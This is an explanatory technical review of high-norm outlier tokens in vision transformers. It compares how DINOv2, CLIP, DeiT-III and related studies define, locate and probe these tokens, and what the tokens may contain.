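# High-norm outlier tokens and registers across vision transformer families

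## How a vision transformer represents an image, and what counts as an outlier token

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates all the vectors together through a stack of layers. They supply the image features for many computer vision tasks, such as classifying photographs and estimating depth, and many language models that accept pictures use one as their image encoder.

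In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that a few of the vectors in several widely used vision transformers, about 2% in the model they studied most closely, grow to roughly ten times the length of the rest. These long vectors are usually called "high-norm tokens" or "outlier tokens". They sit mostly on plain background, such as sky or a bare wall, and hold little information about the square they started from. They clutter the heat maps people use to see which parts of an image a model relies on, and they can hurt methods that need a good description of every part. Darcet and colleagues got rid of them by training models with a few extra input tokens, called registers, that stand for no part of the image.

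Later studies found outlier tokens in some model families but not in others, and they disagree about several models. Some of that disagreement is about the models themselves, but much of it comes from how each study defines an outlier. Understanding those definitions requires knowing the parts of the network.

### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) splits an image of height H and width W into non-overlapping squares of P by P pixels, giving N = HW/P² patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image yields 196 patches when P is 16, 256 when P is 14, and 784 when P is 8.

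Each patch starts as a list of color values, 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 of them for a 16 × 16 pixel patch. A learned matrix maps this list to a vector of D numbers, and the network adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid. The result, called a patch token, has D coordinates throughout the network. D is 768 in the "Base" size, 1,024 in "Large" and 1,280 in "Huge".

The sequence also includes one token that corresponds to no patch, written [CLS] for "class". It starts with the same learned value for every image. As it passes through the layers, it gathers information from the patch tokens, and its final value serves as the summary of the whole image.

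### Attention, MLP layers and the residual stream

Every layer, or block, has two parts. If z stands for the tokens entering the block, then

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z_next = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

where LN is LayerNorm, a rescaling step explained below.

Attention moves information between tokens. The layer uses three learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value vector from each token. To update token t, it takes the dot product of t's query with every token's key, divides by a constant, and passes the results through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The output for t is the weighted sum of the values, Σ pᵢvᵢ. The block does this in parallel in several "heads" (12 in the Base size). Because the weights sum to one, a token with a very large weight leaves little weight for the others.

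The MLP, or feed-forward layer, processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 coordinates to 3,072 intermediate units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to 768 coordinates. Each neuron therefore adds a fixed vector to the token, scaled by the neuron's activation. A neuron with a very large activation on one token can shift that token far along this vector without changing neighboring tokens.

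The attention and MLP layers each add their output to a token's existing vector. At the end of the network, the token is therefore the sum of its starting vector and everything these layers added. This running sum is called the residual stream. A researcher can find which layers lengthened a token's vector by measuring it before and after each one.

"Length" here means the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. One coordinate can dominate it. For example, a token with 768 coordinates, each of size 1, has a norm of about 28. If one coordinate changes to 150, the norm rises to about 153, even though the other 767 are unchanged. A single coordinate that is far larger than the rest is called a massive activation.

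Each block applies LayerNorm to the tokens in the residual stream before passing them to its attention and MLP layers. For every token, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift, so the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) give the same output. The attention and MLP layers therefore receive roughly a token's direction, but not its raw length. The residual stream keeps the length, so when a later layer adds an update of ordinary size to a very long token, the token's direction hardly changes.

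### Maps and probes

An attention map shows the weights that link [CLS] to the patches, arranged in the shape of the image and usually averaged over the heads of the last layer. Such maps became popular with DINO, a training method that Caron, Touvron and colleagues introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021). DINO's maps traced the outlines of objects even though the network was trained without labels, and later models failed to produce maps as clean. The review *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) quotes a comparison in which masks made by thresholding DINO's attention reach a Jaccard similarity (a measure of overlap with the true object) of 45.9, against 27.3 for a vision transformer trained with labels.

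A linear probe tests what information a token contains. The researcher freezes the network, collects one kind of token from many images, and trains a single linear layer on those tokens to predict, for example, the image's class, the patch's position in the grid, or the patch's colors. Accurate predictions show that the information is present in a form that a linear layer can extract, but not that the network uses it. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a linear layer can't extract.

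### Five ways of training the same architecture

The families that matter for outlier tokens share almost the same architecture and differ mainly in training.

DINO uses self-distillation. A student network and a teacher network with the same architecture receive random crops of one image. The teacher gets only two large crops, while the student also gets several small ones. Training adjusts the student's output, computed from [CLS], to match the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Centering and sharpening the teacher's output keep the two networks from producing the same output for every image.

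Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) kept this loss in *DINOv2* and added another for individual patches. They hid some patches from the student and trained it to match the teacher's outputs for those patches, which the teacher could see. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters this way, then distilled it into smaller models by training them to imitate it.

OpenAI's CLIP and its open-source counterpart OpenCLIP learn from captioned images. An image encoder and a text encoder train together, so that each image's vector moves toward its own caption's vector and away from those of other captions.

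The DeiT-III recipe (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022) trains a network to predict the class of each image, with a loss that compares the prediction with a human label.

A masked autoencoder (MAE) receives an image with some areas hidden and reconstructs the missing pixels.

These objectives differ in how directly they train patch tokens. MAE's loss concerns only patches, while DINOv2 has one loss for the image summary and another for the patches. In DINO, CLIP and DeiT-III, the loss depends on patch tokens only through the image summary, so training does not directly reward a patch token for keeping a description of its own patch.

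| Family | Training signal | Training data | Main released sizes | Patch size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Self-distillation | ImageNet-1k, without labels | S, B | 16 and 8 |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation and masked patches | LVD-142M | S, B, L, g | 14 |
| CLIP | Image–text matching | OpenAI's own image–text pairs | B, L | 16 (B), 14 (L) |
| OpenCLIP | Image–text matching | LAION-2B | B, L, H, G | 16 (B), 14 (L, H, G) |
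| DeiT-III | Labels | ImageNet-1k, or ImageNet-21k first | S, M, B, L, H | 16, but 14 for H |
| MAE | Pixel reconstruction | ImageNet-1k | B, L, H | 16, but 14 for H |

The letters in model names stand for Small (about 21 million parameters), Medium, Base (86 million), Large (307 million), Huge (632 million) and giant (1.1 billion in DINOv2). ViT-L/14, for example, is a Large vision transformer with 14-pixel patches. ImageNet-1k has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-21k, which some papers call ImageNet-22k, has 14 million images. LVD-142M contains 142 million images that Oquab and colleagues assembled by searching web data for pictures similar to those in curated collections.

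For their register experiments, Darcet and colleagues trained their own DINOv2 ViT-L and DeiT-III ViT-B on ImageNet-22k, and their own OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on licensed Shutterstock images. Most later studies use the public DINOv2 and OpenCLIP checkpoints instead, so two papers' results on "DINOv2-L" could differ because the models were trained on different data. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026), a replication of the register work across model families, lists LVD-142M as training data for both DINO and DINOv2, but Caron and colleagues trained DINO on ImageNet.

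### How long is too long?

An outlier token is a patch token whose norm is far above that of the other patch tokens in the same model, so which tokens qualify depends on the threshold chosen for "far above".

Darcet and colleagues plotted the norms of DINOv2 ViT-g's output tokens and found two separate peaks. Most tokens had norms between 0 and 100, while a small group had much higher norms. They classified tokens with norms above 150 as outliers. These made up 2.37% of tokens, or about six in an image of 256 patches. They chose this cutoff by hand and warned that it can vary across models.

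The norm threshold for outliers varies between models, even within one family. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, kept 150 for DINOv2 ViT-L but used 75 for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, formally defined a token with vector v as an outlier if ‖v‖₂ > τ, where τ is a threshold fixed in advance. They set τ to 60 for CLIP ViT-B/16 and to 100 for the two versions of CLIP ViT-L/14.

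A threshold chosen for one model therefore doesn't necessarily work for another. DINOv2's cutoff of 150 would miss tokens in CLIP ViT-B/16 with norms between 60 and 150, all of which Ro and colleagues count as outliers. The same cutoff would label nearly every token in DeiT-III Small an outlier, since Baxevanakis and colleagues measured most norms in that model at between 200 and 900, with a tail up to 1,400.

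Baxevanakis and colleagues use a percentile threshold. They pass 5,000 images through each model, pool the token norms, and label the top 2% as outliers. This threshold adapts to any scale, which makes model families much easier to compare, but it always labels 2% of tokens as outliers, even if none are unusual.

An invented example shows both failures. Suppose four models each process one image of 100 patches:

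- **Model A** has 97 tokens with norms between 30 and 60 (median about 45) and three at 300, 310 and 320.
- **Model B** has a single hump, with all 100 tokens between 40 and 60 (median 50).
- **Model C** has 97 tokens between 10 and 20 (median about 15) and three at 90, 95 and 100.
- **Model D** has 100 tokens spread from 200 to 1,400 (median 550), with no gap anywhere.

| Model | Tokens above 150 | Tokens above 75 | Tokens in the top 2% | Largest norm ÷ median |
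|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7.1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6.7 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2.5 |

The token norms in models A and C have the same structure at different scales, but the cutoff of 150 separates the outliers only in A. The percentile rule selects two tokens in every model. In B, those two have norms barely above average, and in A and C the rule misses one of the three tokens that obviously belong together. Neither rule gives a sensible answer for D, because its norms have a long tail with no natural cutoff.

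Real models resemble all of these. In the histograms of Baxevanakis and colleagues, OpenCLIP-B has two distinct humps, and its high-norm tokens appear as bright spots in an image of the norms. DeiT-III Small has one skewed hump with a long tail, and its image is noisy, without clear spots. DINOv2-B has a narrow, symmetric hump and a clean image. The shape of the histogram is better evidence than either rule. Almost any cutoff works if it falls inside a gap, but without a gap the count of "outliers" mostly reflects the rule.

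A percentage cutoff selects tokens whether or not a model has a separate high-norm group. Baxevanakis and colleagues apply their top 2% cutoff to DINOv2-S as a contrast, and say that the model lacks high-norm tokens. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, take the top 2.37% of patch tokens at layer 8 of the same model and call them outliers. But the 2.37% figure comes from the output of ViT-g, a model about fifty times larger, and Darcet and colleagues saw outliers only in the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes they examined, from Large upward. When Varma and colleagues removed the five most active features they had extracted from these tokens, the similarity of the model's representations to the originals fell by just 0.31%. They interpret this as a finding about the role of outlier tokens,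 but it may equally be the effect of disturbing a few ordinary tokens with above-average norms. Telling these apart would require a histogram that shows a separate group of high-norm tokens at that layer.

### High attention without high norm

Darcet and colleagues use "artifact", "outlier" and "high-norm token" almost interchangeably. Baxevanakis and colleagues usefully distinguish attention artifacts from outlier tokens. An attention artifact is a spot of very high [CLS] attention on an uninformative patch, and it appears in the attention map. An outlier token is a token whose vector has a high norm. It appears in what they call the feature map, which displays the norm of each output token, arranged in the shape of the image.

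In DINOv2 ViT-g, the model at the center of the original analysis, the attention map and the output-norm map look nearly the same, so failing to distinguish high-attention tokens from outliers did no harm. In DINOv2-L, Baxevanakis and colleagues found a dominant spot in the attention map on a patch with an unremarkable output norm. By their definitions, that patch's token is a high-attention token but not an outlier.

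A high norm does not by itself draw attention to a token, because attention weights depend on tokens after LayerNorm, which has already removed their length. A token draws attention from [CLS] only if its direction gives it a key that matches the [CLS] query. High norm and high attention will still often occur together. When one massive activation dominates a token, LayerNorm turns it into nearly the same vector for every image, and a key matrix can easily learn to respond to a vector that barely changes. *SinkPruner* (2026), which presents a method for discarding surplus image tokens in multimodal language models, compares attention maps with norm maps for a series of images and finds that the vision encoder's attention spikes consistently fall on a small set of high-norm tokens.

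The two maps can also differ because they usually describe different points in the network. The last layer computes its attention from the tokens that enter it, while the feature map shows the tokens that leave it. Any change the last block makes to a token's norm therefore appears in the feature map but not in the attention map. Ro and colleagues avoid this mismatch by measuring norms at the input of the layer whose attention they analyze.

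A token can pass the outlier test at one layer and fail it at the next, so two groups can classify it differently without either making an error. Jiang and colleagues noticed that the largest norms in DINOv2-L occur in the last layer, which makes outliers hard to pick out there, so they identify them one layer earlier. Baxevanakis and colleagues measure the same architecture at the final output. It also matters whether norms are measured before or after the final LayerNorm, since LayerNorm would bring all tokens to roughly similar lengths and hide most of the effect. Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues both measure before it.

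In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) use "artifact" in yet another sense, for a background patch whose token has high cosine similarity to the [CLS] token. To measure how common these artifacts are, they take ImageNet pictures with one annotated object and record how often the top-scoring patch lies inside the object's box. The rate is 42.7% for a label-trained vision transformer with high-norm tokens, against 68.4% for a ResNet, an older convolutional design. For the DINO vision transformer, which has no high-norm tokens, it is only 45.3%, against 71.1% for a ResNet trained with the same method. By this measure DINO has many artifacts. This is compatible with the finding of Darcet and colleagues that DINO's norms contain no outliers, because cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors.

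## DINOv2: where and when outlier tokens appear

Darcet and colleagues found outlier tokens while investigating why DINOv2 did badly in LOST, a method for finding objects without labels. DINOv2's features worked well for segmentation and depth estimation, and LOST had worked very well with the original DINO. The outliers were a small number of vectors with very large norms in DINOv2's output.

### The failure at object discovery

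Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, designed LOST to draw a box around one object in an image. It needs only a trained vision transformer, from which it takes the key vector of every patch in the last attention layer. It relies on two assumptions: patches of an object resemble each other more than they resemble the background, and the object covers less of the image than the background does. A patch on the object should therefore resemble few other patches. Writing f_p for the key of patch p, LOST works as follows:

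1. Link two patches p and q if f_p · f_q ≥ 0, and count each patch's links.
2. Take the patch with the fewest links as the seed.
3. Among the patches with the fewest links (typically 100 of them), keep those linked to the seed. Call this set S, and count the seed as part of it.
4. Mark every patch q for which the sum of f_q · f_s over all s in S is at least zero, and draw a box around the connected marked region that contains the seed.

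The usual score is corloc ("correct localization"), the percentage of images in which the predicted box has an intersection over union above 0.5 with a labeled box. This means that the area the two boxes share is more than half the total area they cover. For example, a box of the right size passes if it is shifted sideways by less than a third of its width.

On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, Siméoni and colleagues reached a corloc of 61.9 with a Small DINO model and 60.1 with a Base one. Two older convolutional networks trained with labels scored 42.0 and 33.5. Darcet and colleagues got 35.3 from their DINOv2 ViT-L. Jiang and colleagues later got 32.2 from the public DINOv2 ViT-L, even after picking the best result among keys, queries and values from the last four layers.

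The comparison isn't exact, because the DINO and DINOv2 models differ in size and patch size, and Darcet and colleagues also added a bias to the matrix of patch similarities. But these differences probably don't explain a gap of about 27 points. Moving from Small to Base lowered DINO's score by less than two points, and halving its patch size lowered it by about six.

The steps of LOST suggest how outlier tokens could harm its results. If a patch of sky has a key that points away from nearly all the others, it has very few links, and LOST may choose it as the seed even though it belongs to no object. A key's length doesn't affect this choice, since a link depends only on the sign of the dot product. Length matters in step 4, where the sum equals f_q · (Σ f_s) and one very long key can outweigh many ordinary ones. Baxevanakis and colleagues found tokens with unusually long keys in the last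 block of DINOv2-L. Darcet and colleagues plotted LOST's intermediate maps, which were much cleaner for a DINOv2 model trained with registers than for one without.

### Layer, training time and model size

Most of the original measurements come from DINOv2 ViT-g, the giant model with 40 layers. Its outliers are the 2.37% of tokens with output norms above 150. Darcet and colleagues found that the norms of these tokens separate from the rest at around layer 15.

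*SINDER* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2024), a paper on repairing these tokens, also reports that the high-norm tokens in the public ViT-g became evident only after layer 15. Over 500 random ImageNet validation images, their last-layer norm averaged 434.0, compared with 57.6 for ordinary tokens. The ratio, about 7.5, is somewhat below the rough factor of ten that Darcet and colleagues gave.

Darcet and colleagues also plotted the norms at successive points in training. They found no outliers during the first third, after which a group of tokens with much higher norms appeared. *DINOv3* (2025) lists 625,000 training steps for DINOv2 ViT-g, which puts the change at roughly step 208,000.

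Finally, they compared six model sizes and saw outliers only from Large (about 300 million parameters) upward, not in Tiny, Small or Base.

### Plain patches, borders and stripes

To find out which patches become outliers, Darcet and colleagues took each patch's vector right after the patch embedding layer, before any attention, and computed its cosine similarity to its four immediate neighbors. Patches whose tokens later became outliers were much more similar to their neighbors than other patches were. This agrees with where the high-norm tokens appear in the norm maps.

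Outliers tend to form where patches are redundant, but most redundant patches stay ordinary. In an image of 256 patches, a sky that fills a third of the frame covers about 85 patches, while the whole image has only about six outliers at the average rate. Something other than redundancy must therefore determine which sky patches become outliers.

Darcet and colleagues counted how often each grid position held an outlier and found more outliers near the borders than in the center. At some positions, more than 20% of tokens had a high norm, over eight times the overall rate in ViT-g. They attribute this to people usually photographing objects in the middle of the frame, with background around them. That is plausible, but ordinary photographs can't separate the effect of a patch being near the border from the effect of a patch being plain. Images with objects at the edges and a blank center would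 be a better test.

The same map contained vertical stripes, which Darcet and colleagues traced to how the training code resizes position embeddings, the learned vectors that encode each patch's place. Photographs can't explain the stripes, because they have none at fixed places. DINOv2 stores the embeddings as a 16 by 16 grid, which the code also shrinks to 7 by 7 during training to fit small crops of the image. The sampling points for the smaller grid lie about 2.3 columns apart. Bicubic interpolation without antialiasing computes each new value from only the few nearest columns, so columns close to a sampling point count for much more than those midway between two. Training on small crops therefore adjusts some position embeddings much more than others.

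When Darcet and colleagues passed equal gradients backward through this resizing step, they got a striped pattern like the one in the outlier map. They then trained their own models with antialiasing, which spreads the weight more evenly, and the stripes disappeared. Those models also differed from the official one in other ways, but the match between the two patterns makes resizing a convincing explanation for the stripes. The outliers remained, as did the excess near the borders, so the resizing step influenced where outliers appeared but did not cause them.

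### The replication, and a small model as a control

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the analysis on the public ViT-g and confirmed the main results. High-norm tokens show up clearly in the model's output. The researchers estimate that an outlier patch is about 2.5 times as likely as a normal patch to lie in a redundant, low-information area. Their probes of what the tokens contain also agreed with the original results.

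DINOv2-S showed the opposite pattern. Its "outliers", defined as the 2% of tokens with the highest norms, did not favor redundant regions, and normal patches resembled their neighbors more than the outliers did.

DINOv2-S is a useful control because the same cutoff rule selects more distinctive patches there. This counts against the idea that plain patches, such as sky and walls, always end up with somewhat longer vectors in DINOv2. The link between high norm and redundancy in ViT-g seems to belong to the separate group of very long tokens.

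Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, offer further evidence that DINOv2-S lacks this group. They recorded the three largest values at every layer of vision and language models, and found no massive activations in DINOv2-S. This adds to the doubt about whether Varma and colleagues, who worked on that model, studied the same kind of token as Darcet and colleagues. It doesn't settle the matter, because a token can also have a high norm if many of its coordinates are moderately large.

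Baxevanakis and colleagues did find some tokens in the small model's last block with unusually long keys and unusually short queries and values, but most of these tokens had ordinary norms at the output.

### Does DINOv2-L have outlier tokens?

The Large model is harder to classify because Darcet and colleagues count it among the sizes with outliers, while Baxevanakis and colleagues observe high attention without high norm.

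Two other studies followed the same public model through its layers. Jiang and colleagues ran 1,000 ImageNet images through it and recorded the largest patch norm after every attention and MLP step. The norm jumped at the MLP of layer 17 (the 24 layers are numbered from 0), and patches that receive a lot of [CLS] attention appeared soon afterward. The largest norm dropped again in the last layer's output, so they identified outliers at layer 22 instead.

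Sun and colleagues had already found that, in DINOv2-L, fewer than four activations were far larger than the rest at the second-to-last layer. These massive activations occurred in the same feature dimensions across images, but on different patches. They appeared in the later layers and were absent from the final layer's output.

| Study | DINOv2-L model | Where they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
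| Darcet and colleagues | Their own, trained on ImageNet-22k | Final output | Clear outliers |
| Baxevanakis and colleagues | Public | Final output | Attention artifacts, but few high norms |
| Jiang and colleagues | Public | Every layer | Outliers from layer 17; largest norm drops in the last layer |
| Sun and colleagues | Public | Every layer | Massive activations in late layers, none at the final output |

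In the public model, the last block shortens outlier tokens by adding a vector that points the opposite way, since a block can only add to the residual stream. If a token enters with one coordinate at 300 and leaves with it at 20, for example, the block has added −280 to that coordinate. The last layer's attention map is computed from the tokens before this change, so it shows the artifact, while the map of output norms mostly doesn't. Patches with high attention but not high norm in the final output were probably high-norm tokens one layer earlier.

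One could check this directly by measuring the layer 22 norms of the patches that Baxevanakis and colleagues flagged in the attention map. The block-by-block maps in their appendix nearly do this. They get worse after the middle of the network, improve for a few blocks and then get worse again, a less regular pattern than one rise followed by one fall. The appendix also reports that a very small number of high-norm tokens remain in the final output and are enough to spoil the map there. Some of the irregularity may come from how such maps use color. If the scale stretches to fit the largest value, one extreme token makes all the others look alike, so changing a single token can change the map's appearance a lot. Histograms at each layer would be more reliable.

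The point of measurement doesn't fully explain the differing results. Darcet and colleagues also measured at the final output, and their own DINOv2-L had obvious outliers there, while the public model of the same name mostly doesn't. The two models had different training data, only Darcet and colleagues' model used antialiased position embeddings, and the public one was distilled. Any of these differences might determine whether the last block removes the extra length, but the four studies don't vary them one at a time.

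Outliers inside the public model can impair its results even though its output is clean. Its corloc with LOST is 32.2, as poor as that of the model whose outliers remain visible in the output. LOST takes its features from inside the attention layers, where the high-norm tokens have already had their effect.

### How far the size and training results reach

Darcet and colleagues proposed that outliers form in large models after sufficiently long training. The evidence for this is good within DINOv2 but much weaker for a general rule, because it comes from one training recipe in which several things change together.

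DINOv2 Small and Base have 12 layers, Large has 24, and giant has 40. Outliers form at layer 17 in Large and around layer 15 in giant, both beyond the depth of the smaller models. Depth could therefore explain why Small and Base lack outliers as well as parameter count does. However, 12 layers can be enough under other kinds of training, since Jiang and colleagues found outliers in a 12-layer OpenCLIP model.

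The public DINOv2 checkpoints differ in training as well as size, because only the smaller ones were distilled. A difference between the public DINOv2-B and DINOv2-g could therefore come from size, distillation or both.

Results from other families are evidence against a universal threshold of about 300 million parameters. Darcet and colleagues saw outliers in Base models trained with the OpenCLIP and DeiT-III recipes, and said they couldn't fully determine which aspects of training cause the outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that OpenCLIP-B has at least as many high-norm tokens as the much larger OpenCLIP-H.

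The finding about training time has a similar limitation. The number of updates, the number of images seen and the position in every training schedule all advance together during a single run. Outliers appear after a third of the run, but that isn't enough to tell which of these matters, or whether outliers would also appear after a third of a longer or shorter run.

*DINOv3* reports high-norm patches in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a newer recipe. After 150,000 steps without any countermeasure, these patches appeared in the sky and other plain areas, so the phenomenon is not peculiar to the original DINOv2 runs. They were present well before step 208,000, around when they emerged in DINOv2 ViT-g. A larger model may need fewer steps to form them, although the data and the recipe also changed. The tokens could have appeared much earlier than step 150,000, which is where these test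 runs ended.

DINOv2's Base model may have no outliers only because its training stopped too soon. Training it for several times as long would test that. To separate the effects of depth and parameter count, one could train a deep, narrow model and a shallow, wide one with equal numbers of parameters on the same data, and record the token norms at every layer throughout training.

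## Do outlier tokens carry information about the image?

An outlier token in DINOv2 ViT-g has a norm seven or eight times that of the tokens around it, and researchers disagree about what it contains. Darcet and colleagues think it stores information about the whole image, in a patch whose own content is not needed. Wang and colleagues found that outlier tokens point in almost the same direction regardless of the image, and concluded that they contain hardly any information about it. Sun and colleagues, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, argue that such tokens add a constant to the output of attention.

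These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a long vector can be nearly constant across images and still vary enough for a classifier to predict the image's class from it. The evidence, most of it from register tokens, suggests that the network makes little use of this variation.

### What linear probes find

Darcet and colleagues first probed the tokens of ViT-g for local information. A linear probe predicted the correct grid position for 41.7% of normal tokens but only 22.8% of outliers, and its average distance from the true position was 0.79 for normal tokens and 5.09 for outliers. A second probe, which reconstructed the patch's pixels, had an error of 18.38 on normal tokens and 25.23 on outliers. Outliers occur mostly on plain patches, and a patch of even blue sky should be easier to reconstruct than a patch of fur. The higher error on outliers is therefore stronger evidence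 that they hold less local information than the difference in error alone suggests.

Baxevanakis and colleagues found an even larger gap in position accuracy on the public ViT-g, 45.5% for normal tokens against 7.6% for outliers. But 7.6% is still far above chance. Their baseline, a probe that always guesses the center of the image, is off by 14.15 patches on average, which corresponds to a grid of about 37 by 37. A random guess on that grid would be right about 0.07% of the time. The outliers' preference for certain positions could explain a little of the difference, but probably not a factor of a hundred. Outlier tokens therefore seem to lose most, but not all, of their local information.

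The local probes may also exaggerate how much local information outliers lose. Baxevanakis and colleagues appear to have trained one probe on all tokens and then scored outliers and normal tokens separately. Because only 2% of the training tokens are outliers, such a probe mainly fits normal tokens. It could fail on a much longer vector that points in a different direction, even if that vector contains the information. A probe trained on outliers alone would be a fairer test.

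To test for global information, Darcet and colleagues picked one token at random from each image, either an outlier or a normal one, and trained a logistic regression to classify the image from that token alone. Outliers did better than normal tokens on all 14 datasets they tried. These are eight of them, with accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | [CLS] | Normal token | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|---|
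| Aircraft | 87.3 | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Cars | 91.5 | 10.8 | 85.2 |
| CUB (birds) | 91.3 | 18.6 | 84.9 |
| Flowers | 99.7 | 59.5 | 99.6 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 73.2 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 99.3 |
| Places205 | 66.4 | 53.1 | 55.1 |
| ImageNet-1k | 86.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 |

The aircraft result is hard to explain unless outlier tokens store information about the whole image. A random patch from a photograph of an airplane often shows sky or tarmac, which is little help in identifying the type of airplane. An outlier token usually starts as such a patch, yet it can be used to identify the type 79.1% of the time. The token must have picked up that information from other patches through attention.

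On ImageNet, however, outliers lead normal tokens by only 3.2 points. The size of the training set may explain the small gap. ImageNet and Places205 each have more than a million training images, while the aircraft and car datasets have fewer than ten thousand. A classifier with a million examples can learn to use weak cues in a random patch. The replication by Baxevanakis and colleagues fits this guess. They trained on only 200,000 ImageNet images, and normal tokens scored much lower than in the original study, while outliers scored about the same.

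| ImageNet probe | [CLS] | Normal token | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darcet and colleagues, ViT-g | 86.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Baxevanakis and colleagues, ViT-g | 81.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues, ViT-L | 85.6 | 73.3 | 84.5 |
| Baxevanakis and colleagues, ViT-S | 74.8 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

Jiang and colleagues compared outliers with a stronger baseline, a normal token always taken from the middle of the image, where the object usually is. Outliers still scored 11 points higher and came close to [CLS]. In DINOv2-S, which has no separate group of high-norm tokens, the 2% of tokens with the highest norms scored only 1.4 points higher than the others. The global content therefore seems to belong to true outliers, not simply to the tokens with the highest norms.

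Darcet and colleagues hypothesized from these results that large, well-trained models recognize redundant patches and use their tokens to "store, process and retrieve global information". The probe results support the claim about storage, but a probe on the final output cannot show whether later layers read the information back, as retrieval would require.

### A direction set by the weights

Wang and colleagues measured the angles between outlier tokens in the public ViT-g, using 500 ImageNet validation images. Outliers from the same image were 3.1 degrees apart on average, compared with 72.8 degrees for patch tokens of any kind. After averaging the outliers within each image, they found a mean angle of only 5.5 degrees between the averages of different images. They concluded that high-norm tokens "primarily contain no input information", whether local or global.

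If the direction doesn't depend on the image, the weights alone might determine it. Wang and colleagues took this idea from the power method, which finds a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. Suppose a matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 1.3 and leaves the second unchanged. After 25 multiplications, (1, 1) becomes about (706, 1) and (0.1, 1) becomes about (71, 1). Both vectors are now much longer and lie within a degree of the first axis, even though they started in very different directions.

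A transformer layer is not a matrix, because its LayerNorm, attention and MLP are all nonlinear. Wang and colleagues approximated each of the 40 layers with a matrix by assuming that the input consists of a single token, x, with D coordinates:

1. **LayerNorm.** Subtracting the mean is multiplication by A₀ = I − (1/D)J, where I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. The learned scale is a diagonal matrix A₁, and the learned shift is b₁. They ignored the division by the standard deviation.
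2. **Attention.** The softmax over a single token always gives a weight of 1, so the queries and keys have no effect. That leaves the value matrix A₂ and the output matrix A₃, with their biases b₂ and b₃. DINOv2 then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, which is another diagonal matrix, A₄. Altogether, Attention(x) ≈ A₄(A₃(A₂(A₁A₀x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃). This has the form Ax + b, with A = A₄A₃A₂A₁A₀.
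3. **MLP.** No matrix reproduces the nonlinear part exactly, so they passed 100,000 random inputs through it and fitted a matrix by least squares. This gives MLP(x) ≈ Cx + d.
4. **The whole layer.** The attention step turns x into x + Ax + b, and the MLP adds its own output to that. The result is Ex + f, where E = (I + C)(I + A) and f = (I + C)b + d.

The layers from 0 to i together multiply the token by G = EᵢEᵢ₋₁⋯E₀. A singular value decomposition writes this product as

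G x = s₁(v₁·x)u₁ + s₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

where the u's are perpendicular unit vectors, the v's are too, and the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … say how strongly G stretches each component. If s₁ is much larger than the others, Gx points almost along u₁ for nearly any x. This vector, the leading left singular vector, depends only on the weights.

Wang and colleagues found that u₁ was very close to the average direction of the real outliers at each layer from about layer 20 onward. After layer 19, even the prediction from a single layer's attention block alone was within 40 degrees of that average. This is far better than chance, because two random directions in the model's 1,536 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular. They also shrank the singular values throughout the network and saw fewer high-norm tokens, so the large singular values probably help cause the outliers.

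But the derivation cannot show that outlier tokens hold no global information, because it assumes a single token, and a token can only get information about the rest of the image by attending to other tokens. The measured angles are therefore the only evidence for the claim that outliers are empty.

The linear model also doesn't explain why only about 2% of tokens become outliers. It would pull almost every token toward u₁, while in the real network most tokens keep their own directions. Something in the patch or its surroundings must trigger the change, and an obvious candidate is the MLP's nonlinear step, which the least-squares fit smooths over. In the real network, LayerNorm removes a token's length before each block, so a long token doesn't receive proportionally larger updates and its norm can't compound as it does in the example with the factor of 1.3. The theory predicts the direction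 of existing outliers well, but it fits less well in layers 15 to 19, where they form.

### A small angle in a long vector

An angle of 5.5 degrees sounds negligible, but the vectors are very long. A rough calculation, which appears in neither paper, shows how much room this leaves. Suppose the average outlier in each image strays independently from one common direction. In a space with many dimensions, independent deviations are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the angle between two images is about √2 times the deviation of each. Each image then strays by 5.5/√2, or about 3.9 degrees. The outliers' average norm is 434, so the part perpendicular to the common direction has a length of about

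434 × sin(3.9°) ≈ 30.

Normal tokens have an average norm of 57.6, so the part of an outlier that varies between images is about half as long as a whole normal token.

A linear probe can easily read the part of an outlier token that varies between images. If the token is c + δ, where c is the common vector and δ is the varying part, a probe with weights w and bias b computes w·(c + δ) + b = w·δ + (w·c + b). Since w·c is the same for every image, training can cancel it by adjusting b.

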